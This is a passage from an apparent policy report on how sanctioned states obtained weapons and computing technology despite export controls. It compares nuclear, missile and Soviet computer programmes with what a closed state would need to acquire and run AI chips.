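North Korea trained many of its specialists abroad. According to official Chinese figures, 1,086 North Koreans were in postgraduate study in China in 2015. One doctoral student at the Harbin Institute of Technology worked on a damping technology that has uses in missile launchers. After the UN tightened its rules, he and at least 11 others left Harbin in 2017, while some other North Koreans switched to subjects such as management. The state also sends out buyers with technical knowledge. A purchasing agent whom the United States sanctioned in 2023 has the same name as a Pyongyang researcher who published on materials and metal casting, and if they are the same man, he would have known exactly what to ask for. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* reports that some North Korean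 embassies now have science and technology attachés who buy goods and gather research papers in bulk, and it lists AI among the subjects that interest them.

Kim Jong Un has rewarded scientists with new apartment blocks in Pyongyang, including a street of towers that opened in 2015. Such privileges are a sign that the programme has first claim on resources, but its share of the budget is much harder to establish. In an American court case, a defector with knowledge of Office 39, which raises money for the Kim family, said that 95% of the income from coal went to the military and its weapons programmes. The figure is from one man's account, but the priority it implies fits North Korea's history. The country launched its first multi-stage long-range rocket in August 1998, at the end of a famine that had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

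Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council responded to six North Korean nuclear tests and many missile launches with ten resolutions imposing sanctions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The arsenal still grew, and RUSI's *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 estimate of about 50 weapons and enough material for up to 90. The sanctions may still have raised costs and caused delays, but nobody can observe how large the arsenal would be without them.

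### Iran's centrifuges

Iran also began with Khan's network. In 1987, during the war with Iraq, Iranian officials bought drawings and sample parts for the P-1, an early Pakistani centrifuge, from the network's representatives in Dubai. Khan had based the P-1 on designs he took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. In a second deal in the mid-1990s, Iran bought another set of drawings and parts for about 500 centrifuges. Many of the parts were worn or badly made. Iran did not enrich uranium in a full-sized cascade, a group of centrifuges linked by pipes, until April 2006, 19 years after the first purchase.

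By then Iran's workshops were making most of the parts. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, most of them IR-1s, its own version of the P-1. The IR-1 broke down often and enriched less uranium than its design should have allowed, so Iran built more of them. It could tolerate this inefficiency because even a poor centrifuge adds to the stock of enriched uranium, and that stock remains just as useful when someone abroad builds a better machine.

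Home production reduced Iran's dependence on imports, but its centrifuges still needed high-strength metals, carbon fibre and instruments from abroad. Between 2009 and 2012 a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, helped send Iran more than a thousand American-made pressure gauges suitable for enrichment plants. An American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016, long after most of the gauges had arrived.

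The programme also survived sabotage and assassinations. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Assassins killed at least four scientists linked to the programme between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier research on weapons. Iran had halted its organised weapons effort in 2003 but kept many of the staff together in defence research bodies that Fakhrizadeh ran. Within five months of his death, Iran had raised its uranium enrichment to 60%, close to weapons grade. By then thousands of people knew how to build and run the centrifuges, so the programme did not depend on any one specialist.

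Sanctions badly damaged the economy that funded Iran's programmes. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, and the government accepted limits on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal to get the sanctions lifted. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually resumed enrichment. It had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. There is no public evidence that it had built a weapon.

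### Libya and Iraq

Libya received more help from Khan than Iran had. From 1997, while still under international sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, it bought 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type and obtained bomb design documents. Khan's network was supposed to deliver nearly everything an enrichment plant needs, including machine tools for making spare parts.

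In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi renounced the country's nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors found that the Libyans had tested a few small cascades but had never enriched uranium. Much of the equipment was still in storage. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had nobody competent to evaluate the bomb design documents they had obtained.

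Libya had a supplier and plenty of money, so its most obvious difference from Iran was a shortage of engineers. But it also had less time. Iran had 19 years between its first purchase and its first full-sized cascade, while Libya had about six, and Iran had not enriched any uranium six years after its first purchase either. Gaddafi also wanted to end his country's isolation and had begun talks with Britain and the United States before the ship was stopped. Libya might have got further if he had persisted, but it would have had to train engineers first.

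In the 1980s Iraq employed thousands of scientists and technicians on a secret enrichment programme, partly using a method from the 1940s that its own factories could support. The UN imposed sanctions in August 1990, and inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Saddam Hussein tried to keep the specialists and their skills together, but the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that their knowledge had still decayed. They had jobs but could no longer do the work that had made them experts. The second support is therefore limited, because a state can employ a team for a decade and still lose most of the team's expertise.

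### The Soviet copies of IBM's computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet institutes and factories were then producing machines that mostly could not share software. The 1966 national plan called for a compatible family, soon known as Ryad ("row"), with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. According to *How IBM Won*, an archival study by Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), the Soviet leadership accepted in 1967 that its earlier efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with the West was still growing.

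In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, an engineer who was offered the leadership of the Ryad pilot project in February 1967, described how the Soviet government chose a foreign computer design to copy. A commission had decided that January to reproduce one exactly, so that Soviet machines could run foreign software. The government considered buying licences from the British company ICL and from Siemens in West Germany, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time. It did not settle on IBM until the end of 1969. IBM's manuals were the most complete, and some were on sale in Russian translation in ordinary Soviet bookshops.

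Historians and engineers still argue about whether copying was a mistake. Bodrova and Kalinov blame ministries that put their own interests first and leaders who underestimated the importance of computing, and they note that the authorities ignored alternatives proposed by leading scientists. Levin replies that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write a comparable operating system. A new Soviet design would therefore have started with almost no software. Levin had a personal stake in the decision, but his point about software is persuasive. A better domestic design would also have had to use the same Soviet components.

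Five East European countries joined the project in 1969. The first prototypes appeared in 1971, and production began in 1972. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that public and confidential IBM documents had been more useful for copying than the IBM machines the engineers obtained. The documents explained the system's logic, but Soviet factories still lacked IBM's components. Ryad's engineers used different circuits, so they had to rewrite the lowest layer of instructions for each model.

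Soviet-bloc efforts to copy American computing technology had uneven results. An East German Ryad computer loaded IBM's operating system unmodified and ran programs on it without trouble, while Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on a smaller Soviet model failed. Some of the larger ES-1050 machines reportedly stood idle or barely worked for long periods after delivery. Soviet chip makers copied a family of Texas Instruments circuits pin for pin, but production problems then forced them to change the circuits. The CIA judged the manufacturing methods behind these chips to be five to seven years behind American ones.

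Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, even though a program costs almost nothing to duplicate. Small differences between the machines caused a great many faults. Experienced systems programmers were scarce, and young ones found translating somebody else's code dull. Soviet programmers also did not deeply understand why IBM had structured its systems as it had, so they made no significant improvements of their own.

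Copying still gave the Soviet bloc a standard family of computers and a large supply of foreign programs for civil and military use. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) called the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance. An old computer was far better than none for a country that mainly needed payrolls, plans and engineering calculations. CIA analysts wrote that the country was using "brute force" to bring modern computers into its armed forces and industry, and that the effort was very inefficient and about ten years behind.

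### Why the Soviet lag persisted

IBM delivered its first System/360s in 1965, seven years before Ryad production began. It began replacing them with the System/370 in 1970, but the Soviet counterpart, Ryad II, was only beginning to ship in 1979, eight or nine years later. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to be using computers in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* put the lag in information technology in general at five to ten years or more. Some of these estimates compare new products and others compare the machines in use, but none of them shows the gap closing.

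Even a constant lag is expensive when the technology improves exponentially. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the leader's advantage over a follower is:

ratio = 2^(lag in years ÷ 2)

A seven-year lag means the leader's chips have about 11 times as many transistors as the follower's, and a ten-year lag means 32 times as many. The follower has to improve as fast as the leader just to hold that ratio steady. According to Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only maintain the existing lag.

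The embargo accounts for some of the delay. In an early assessment, the CIA said that Western controls had denied the Soviet Union the equipment for producing modern computers. Even if the Soviet Union could buy that equipment, the CIA thought, by 1975 it might manage to copy a machine that American factories had mastered in 1964. Some equipment still got through. In another report from the 1970s, the CIA noted that the United States, France, Britain and Japan had all supplied machinery for making key Ryad components. Secret buying also exposed the Soviet Union to sabotage. According to Big Think, the CIA made sure that many of the American chips reaching engineers at Zelenograd, the centre of Soviet chip making, were faulty.

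Soviet institutions caused many of the problems. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that factories put production quotas ahead of quality, that managers had little reason to risk anything new, and that design institutes sometimes designed machines their factories could not build. It added that some officials feared people could use computers against the state. The historian Chris Miller told Big Think that American chip makers had a huge civilian market that Soviet ones lacked, and the extra sales gave the Americans more money and practice for the next generation of chips.

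*Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, judges the long-run value of imported technology by whether the buyer can absorb it, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and then build on it. North Korea did all three with its missiles. Ryad achieved the first two to some extent but mostly failed at the third, because its engineers were still adapting one IBM generation when the next came out.

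The effects of isolation are hard to separate from those of central planning. The Soviet Union was already falling further behind before it decided to copy IBM, and East Germany built better Ryad machines than its partners did under much the same embargo. A closed state with better-run companies might therefore stay closer to the leader than the Soviet Union did. But it would still have to wait for each original to appear before copying it, and build or smuggle new production equipment for every generation.

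### Four conditions of success

The cases suggest that the three supports work under four conditions: a patron or neighbour ignores violations, parts have substitutes, the government tolerates delay and high cost, and the technical goal does not change. Russia's weapons production since 2022 is a further test, because Russia had already built its factories when it came under severe export controls.

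| Case | Patron or neighbour | Substitutes for parts | Tolerance of delay and cost | Fixed target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, nuclear weapons and missiles | China, and later Russia | Many | Very high | Largely | Working arsenal |
| Iran, enrichment | No patron; traders in Dubai and China | Many, after long practice | High, with a pause from 2015 | Yes | Large-scale enrichment, no known weapon |
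| Libya, enrichment | None | Few without outside help | Low | Yes | Abandoned in 2003 |
| Iraq, nuclear programme after 1991 | None, and inspectors in the country | Irrelevant once inspectors had destroyed the plant | High at first | Yes | Ended, with skills decaying |
| Soviet Union, general-purpose computers | East Germany, and some Western sellers | Some | High | No | Widely used, always out of date |
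| Russia, weapons since 2022 | China, Turkey, the UAE | Many | High | Mostly | Production rose |

A neighbour can do a lot to keep a sanctioned state going without formally supporting its weapons programme, as China has done for North Korea. King's College London's *North Korea's proliferation & illicit procurement apparatus within China* (2017) found extensive purchasing networks in the border regions that served both the economy and the military. One trading company in the border city of Dandong claimed in 2010 to handle a fifth of all trade between the two countries. Weapons purchases can easily be hidden in that much ordinary trade. Iran had no such patron, so a state may need only a few places where traders don't question purchases, but Iran also took nearly two decades to get its centrifuges working.

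Russia obtained 98% of its imported components for military technology through third countries, according to Feldstein and Brauer, and the UAE's chip exports to Russia in 2022 were 15 times those of 2021. Russia's imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 but had recovered to prewar levels by early 2024. Many of the sellers were old business partners who only had to add a middleman, an advantage that a country with few trading links would not have.

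Substitutes for restricted goods mattered just as much. Russia's own factories make chips with features of about 65 nanometres, some 15 years behind American ones, but its missiles and tanks can use the same chips as household appliances. Engineers add heat sinks and insulation to ordinary chips so that they can replace military-grade ones built to withstand high temperatures. North Korea can also choose between suppliers for most of its needs, which is why one of Salisbury's interviewees objects to the word "chokepoint". China can now supply most goods with both civilian and military uses. The exceptions are narrow, such as rocket-fuel chemicals of a purity that North Korea has had trouble achieving.

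Tolerance of delay explains which states kept going better than it explains which succeeded. North Korea and Iran both spent about two decades or more on work that a richer, open country could have done faster, and both governments let their populations bear the hardship. Libya's government had the money but decided that normal trade was worth more than the bomb. Patience was not enough for Soviet computing, because a computer that arrives 20 years late is obsolete, whereas a 1970s centrifuge is still useful after the same delay.

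Of the four conditions, having a fixed target best explains why Soviet computing fell short of its aim while the weapons programmes in North Korea and Iran largely met theirs. All three states spent heavily, bought secretly and employed capable engineers. The main difference is that a state can deter an attack without matching the latest American warhead, whereas Ryad was meant to keep up with IBM. A fixed target is not enough by itself, since Libya and Iraq had one and failed. Six cases are too few to measure how much each condition contributes, and outsiders may never have heard of programmes that failed early.

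A state's weapons goals can also change. North Korea now plans to build hypersonic gliders, reconnaissance satellites and nuclear-powered submarines, and Salisbury expects these to require new imports in the short term. Some of the technology comes from a few highly specialised suppliers, which are harder to replace than a seller of steel or bearings. Even if these projects fall behind, North Korea will still have the missiles it already knows how to build.

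## Why are AI chips harder to replace than parts for weapons?

A missile factory that loses its supplier of one chip can usually redesign the circuit board to use a different one. A state that wants to train large AI models has far fewer alternatives, because it needs thousands of nearly identical chips that only a few companies can make, and the number needed for frontier work keeps growing.

### What 10,000 H100s could do

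A cluster of 10,000 H100s is a good test case. It would have about seven times the capacity of all the Russian machines known from 2021 and far more than anything documented in North Korea or Iran, but it would be small for a leading AI company.

Nvidia gives the H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, as 1,979 trillion operations a second. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet halves this for ordinary work, because the higher figure assumes that the chip can skip many of the multiplications. That leaves about 10^15 operations a second. For the share of that speed achieved in practice, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40%. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster would perform:

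10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is probably more than GPT-4 needed. Epoch AI, which has estimated the training compute of most large models released up to mid-2025, names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Precision of the estimate | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | 2 months |
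| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Just under 4 months |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | 3.7 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Low | 4 years |

The figure for Grok 4 is very uncertain because it depends on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 70 times what the cluster can do in 100 days.

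The real number may be lower. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of OpenAI's chips, and probably more. He said that using about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needs those chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments.

A government that cares about only one project can ignore customers and pool its country's chips. Berg and Ho calculate that if Washington pooled American companies' chips, the largest project would have four or five times as much compute as it otherwise would, equal to about a year of growth at the recent rate. But a state can pool its chips only once, and even pooled, Russia's known machines as of 2021 would take more than a year to train GPT-4.

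The leading companies' computing power has also grown very fast. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 10,000 H100s equal about a tenth of the first figure but only about 0.6% of the second. Lee, in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025), estimated that the largest single site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, against about half a run for the 10,000 H100s.

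The cluster's electricity needs are easier to meet. Nvidia sells the H100 in servers that hold eight chips each and draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to the server's manual. The cluster would need 1,250 of these servers, which would draw about 13 megawatts, or 14 with the 10% that Berg and Ho allow for cooling and other overheads. The AI chips account for only a little over half of a server's maximum draw. The rest goes to parts such as its two ordinary processors, its fans and the eight cards that connect it to the rest of the cluster. The servers alone would weigh about 160 tonnes, and they need incoming air between 5 and 30°C.

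### Missiles, bombs and clusters

AI chips are harder to replace than weapons parts because they have fewer substitutes, not because AI needs more of them. The North Korean missile that Conflict Armament Research examined contained 290 imported components, so about 35 such missiles would use as many parts as the cluster has H100s. But those components do many different jobs, and dozens of manufacturers make something similar to most of them. A missile's guidance computer has to solve much the same equations as it did in 1990, and an old, cheap chip can do that.

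The H100s in a training run all work on the same problem. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text, then exchanges its calculated adjustments with the others before any group can start the next step. This happens many thousands of times during a run, so one slow chip or connection can hold up thousands of fast chips. Engineers can divide the work unevenly to suit a mix of chips, but this takes skill and loses some speed. A state that buys whatever it can find may therefore end up with a poor AI cluster, even if it builds up a good stock of missile parts the same way.

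Nuclear material needs replacing even less often. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state that stopped producing it tomorrow would still have nearly all of its stock in 2050. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, concluded in 2006 that most plutonium bomb cores would last at least a century. Some parts of a nuclear weapon do need regular replacement. Tritium, a gas that many designs use to increase the yield, decays by about 5.5% a year.

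AI chips break down much sooner than weapon parts. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times during 54 days of training Llama 3.1, and it traced about 220 of the stoppages to the chips or their memory. At that rate, the 10,000 H100s would have two or three such faults a day, and replacing a chip after every fault would use up about 9% of the stock each year. This is an upper estimate, since restarting a chip clears many faults, but a sanctioned state cannot send a broken chip back to Nvidia.

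| | Missile | Nuclear material | Cluster of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Hundreds of varied parts for each missile | Kilograms for each weapon | 10,000 matching chips, plus servers and network |
| Chip generation | Ordinary commercial chips, often of old design | None in the material | Recent data-centre chips |
| Tolerance of old parts | High | Very high | Low at the frontier, higher for a fixed task |
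| Replacement | After firing, or when parts age in storage | Decades; tritium sooner | Up to 9% a year for faults, and new generations as the frontier moves |
| Power and servicing | A battery in flight; occasional checks | Guarded storage | 13 MW whenever it runs at full load; constant repairs and software work |

An ageing cluster can become more useful as methods improve. According to Epoch AI's overview, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A state that only wanted a dependable translator or a program that finds tanks in photographs could therefore treat its AI chips much as it treats missile parts.

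### How companies make an AI chip

Chinese traders and ordinary electronics shops can supply most of what a missile needs, but AI chips come from a production chain with very few companies at each step.

1. **Design.** A company such as Nvidia plans the circuits and writes the software that lets programmers use them. It has no factory of its own for making the chips. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres.
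2. **Manufacture of the processor.** A factory prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into separate chips, called dies. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's manufacturing at the most advanced process nodes, the 3- to 5-nanometre generations. It made the H100 and its successor, Blackwell.
3. **Lithography.** This is the part of manufacturing that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells EUV machines. Factories without them use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and expose the same layer several times to get finer detail. This takes longer and gives more chances for error.
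4. **Memory.** An AI chip can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips on top of each other and placing the stack right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in volume.
5. **Packaging.** TSMC mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of short connections between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit the connections closely enough.

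Production is impossible if any one of these steps is missing. Some steps also have less spare capacity than others. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor manufacturing. They could outbid phone and computer makers for processors, but they were mostly competing with each other for memory.

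Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of what the four companies spent on chip components by the end of 2025, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. A sanctioned state trying to buy HBM secretly would be competing with some of the world's richest companies for a product that has sold out.

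The same concentration makes a secret chip factory unlikely. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert plant for frontier AI chips infeasible at present because it would be too large and complex. They think such plants could become feasible if dangerous AI needed much less compute, but even then a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A closed state that wants AI chips in the next few years will therefore almost certainly have to import them.

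### Russia's factories

Neither Iran nor North Korea is publicly known to have a chip plant as advanced as Russia's. *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023) explains that Russia's 65-nanometre factories can make microcontrollers and specialised military and industrial processors, but cannot make replacements for the server processors Russia used to buy from Intel and AMD.

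Before 2022, Russia had two companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, that designed processors for servers. TSMC made nearly all their chips in Taiwan at 28 nanometres. It stopped supplying them almost as soon as Russia invaded Ukraine. In June 2022, Taiwan restricted exports to Russia of any chip running faster than 25 megahertz, a speed desktop computers passed around 1990.

Russian designers could not easily move their designs to another factory. Each manufacturer has its own design rules, and Urusov says adapting a TSMC design for a different plant is only slightly easier than starting again. Baikal also lost access to new designs from the British company Arm. Russian factories run on foreign equipment, which has become hard to maintain.

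Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre production by 2030, according to Sokolov in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, a level the leading chipmakers reached in 2011. Nvidia's 2015 Titan X, a graphics card with a 28-nanometre chip made by TSMC, performed about 6.6 × 10^12 operations a second and drew up to 250 watts. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 1.5 million of these cards and around 375 megawatts. A modern 28-nanometre chip designed for AI would do considerably better, but Russia would still need a great many chips from an industry that has never made them at this scale.

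Russian "sovereign" AI hardware therefore relies on foreign chips. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov found from its datasheet that the machine takes Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200s, which the United States bans from export to Russia. The company's founder has publicly regretted this dependence. The datasheet does not prove that Delta has sold any of these machines, but a company would have little reason to design one without some way to get the chips.

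Sokolov is a Ukrainian analyst and has reason to stress Russian weakness, but his strongest evidence comes from a website that the Higher School of Economics, a Russian state university, runs for the government's AI effort. It puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Urusov predicted in 2023 that the computing power available to Russian companies and agencies would keep shrinking. He seems to have been right about domestic production, but the training of GigaChat 3 suggests that imports and existing machines filled some of the gap.

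### Huawei and SMIC

China has gone much further. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them without EUV machines. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to dominate the domestic AI server market.

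Huawei ships AI chips in large quantities, but they are weaker than Nvidia's. Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The report put Huawei's total AI chip shipments for 2026 at about 1.5 million, twice the 2025 figure, and cited an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of America's.

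SMIC's main difficulty is yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. Repeated exposure with older machines leaves more defects than EUV does, and a large AI chip is more likely to contain a defect than a small phone chip. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2030. If they succeed, the extra output would make up for a lot of waste.

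High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a second weakness. China could buy it abroad until the end of 2024, when new American controls came in. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December. Nearly two years later, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary computer memory, was reportedly in trial production. Huawei uses HBM of its own design but has not disclosed who manufactures it.

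A source told Reuters that Chinese companies were still getting foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through grey-market dealers, as the Russian outlet CNews reported in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026). If that is right, even AI chips made in China depend partly on smuggling. A memory shortage had helped push up prices for Chinese AI chips by 20 to 50% in two months.

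EUV machines, which nobody has ever sold to China, are the hardest gap to fill. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a working prototype, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants it to produce usable chips by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identifies the mirrors and other precision optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, as a major obstacle. Analysts quoted by United Daily News thought China would take at least ten years to catch up with today's machines. The official date looks optimistic, given these estimates and the work still needed to turn a laboratory prototype into a machine that can print wafers all day in a factory.

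### Do export controls speed up self-reliance?

IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) argues that the blockade sped up China's effort to make its own chips. This is plausible because a new chipmaker needs customers who will put up with its early mistakes, and Alibaba and Tencent had no reason to do that while they could buy from Nvidia. Once the United States restricted Nvidia's chips, Huawei had guaranteed buyers. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model with software tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware attributes much of the demand for those chips to that release.

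*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) takes the opposite view. It estimates that controls had helped keep SMIC about five years behind TSMC, and it argues that Beijing would replace foreign suppliers whether or not Washington restricted them. China's creation of its main state investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls of October 2022, supports the second claim. The paper also argues that selling China more manufacturing equipment would speed up its independence, because Chinese toolmakers test their machines against foreign ones in the same factories.

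The United States has since partly tested this by relaxing its controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product as a way to keep the country dependent on American technology. According to United Daily News, senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Relaxing the controls therefore did not restore the old dependence, which might have lasted if Washington had never imposed them.

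It seems likely that the controls both increased China's determination and made each step more expensive, and the second effect has mattered more so far. China has 14% of its rival's AI computing power, so it has not gained from being cut off, even if it eventually builds a stronger industry as a result. Sanctions can also give a closed state a reason to make its own chips when it lacks the means. Russia had at least as strong a motive as China. The United States put restrictions on the Russian chipmaker Angstrem in 2016, and Russia has tried for years to replace imports with domestic products, but it lacks China's huge electronics industry and domestic market.

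### Would China supply the others?

Huawei says its Ascend 950 chips can each perform 10^15 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100. A closed state would therefore need around 20,000 of them to match the nominal speed of 10,000 H100s. That is less than 3% of the planned 2026 output of the 950PR. Chinese buyers would notice the loss, since demand already exceeds supply, but Beijing could spare that many for an ally if it wanted to. Keeping the ally's share of world computing power steady would be a much bigger commitment, because the number would have to more than triple every year.

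China has good reasons to refuse. In March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, threatened to "essentially shut down" SMIC if it supplied Russia, and Urusov expected Chinese chipmakers to comply. SMIC is still vulnerable to such a threat. Patel and colleagues estimated that more than half the equipment that Huawei's network of chip factories bought in 2024 came from American companies, and thought that the strictest possible controls could cripple existing Chinese plants within six months.

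The threat of American penalties weakens as Chinese toolmakers improve and as Washington imposes the penalties it once held in reserve. By late 2026 Huawei and SMIC had been under American restrictions for years. China already lets ordinary chips flow to Russia in large numbers, and it may come to treat AI chips the same way. But ordinary chips are plentiful and hard to trace to a government decision. A shipment of 20,000 Ascend chips would take scarce chips from Chinese companies that officials have ordered to buy domestic, and would be hard to pass off as the work of a few rogue traders.

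China would also respond differently to each of the three states if they asked for chips. Russia can pay and has the most to offer in return. Iran is under attack, and any chips it received might soon be destroyed. North Korea is under a UN ban on computer imports, which China voted for in 2017, and China may not want its nuclear-armed neighbour to become more capable or independent. There is no public confirmation that any of the three has received Chinese AI chips in large numbers.

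A state that received Huawei's Ascend chips would depend on the company for spare parts and for CANN, the software used to run models on them. China could end the arrangement at any time by withholding the next generation of chips, whereas Pakistan could not take back the centrifuges that A. Q. Khan's network had sold to North Korea.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

The argument so far assumes that a serious AI programme needs tens of thousands of chips, and DeepSeek's V3 model is a good reason to doubt that. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with the American export controls of 2022. Washington extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

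The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or just under two months. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of two dollars an hour for each chip. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4o, a model that V3 roughly matched in DeepSeek's own tests. The 10,000 H100s could do the same work in about ten days. A cluster of 2,048 chips would draw less than 3 megawatts, well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

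The small numbers are real but cover only the final run. DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments, and these can easily take more compute than the run itself. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other research, not final training runs. Berg and Ho add that developers usually need a series of trial runs before they can safely try a much larger model, and those take time as well as chips.

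DeepSeek also had far more than 2,048 chips to experiment with. High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns it, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s by 2021, before the export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the two companies had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, and they may be too high, but even a fifth as many chips would be a large fleet for any of the three closed states.

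DeepSeek published its methods, though, so a follower can skip some of the experiments, as Sber did when it based GigaChat 3 on V3's design. With about 2,000 suitable chips and a team able to keep them running, a closed state might well train a model as good as the best of late 2024 and so reach level 3.

To reach level 4, the state would have to sustain its programme as the frontier moved, and DeepSeek has found this difficult even with China's resources behind it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that their design and software were no longer a problem. He said the core constraint from 2026 to 2028 would be that China could not make enough of them.

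## How do restricted AI chips reach sanctioned buyers, and how many arrive?

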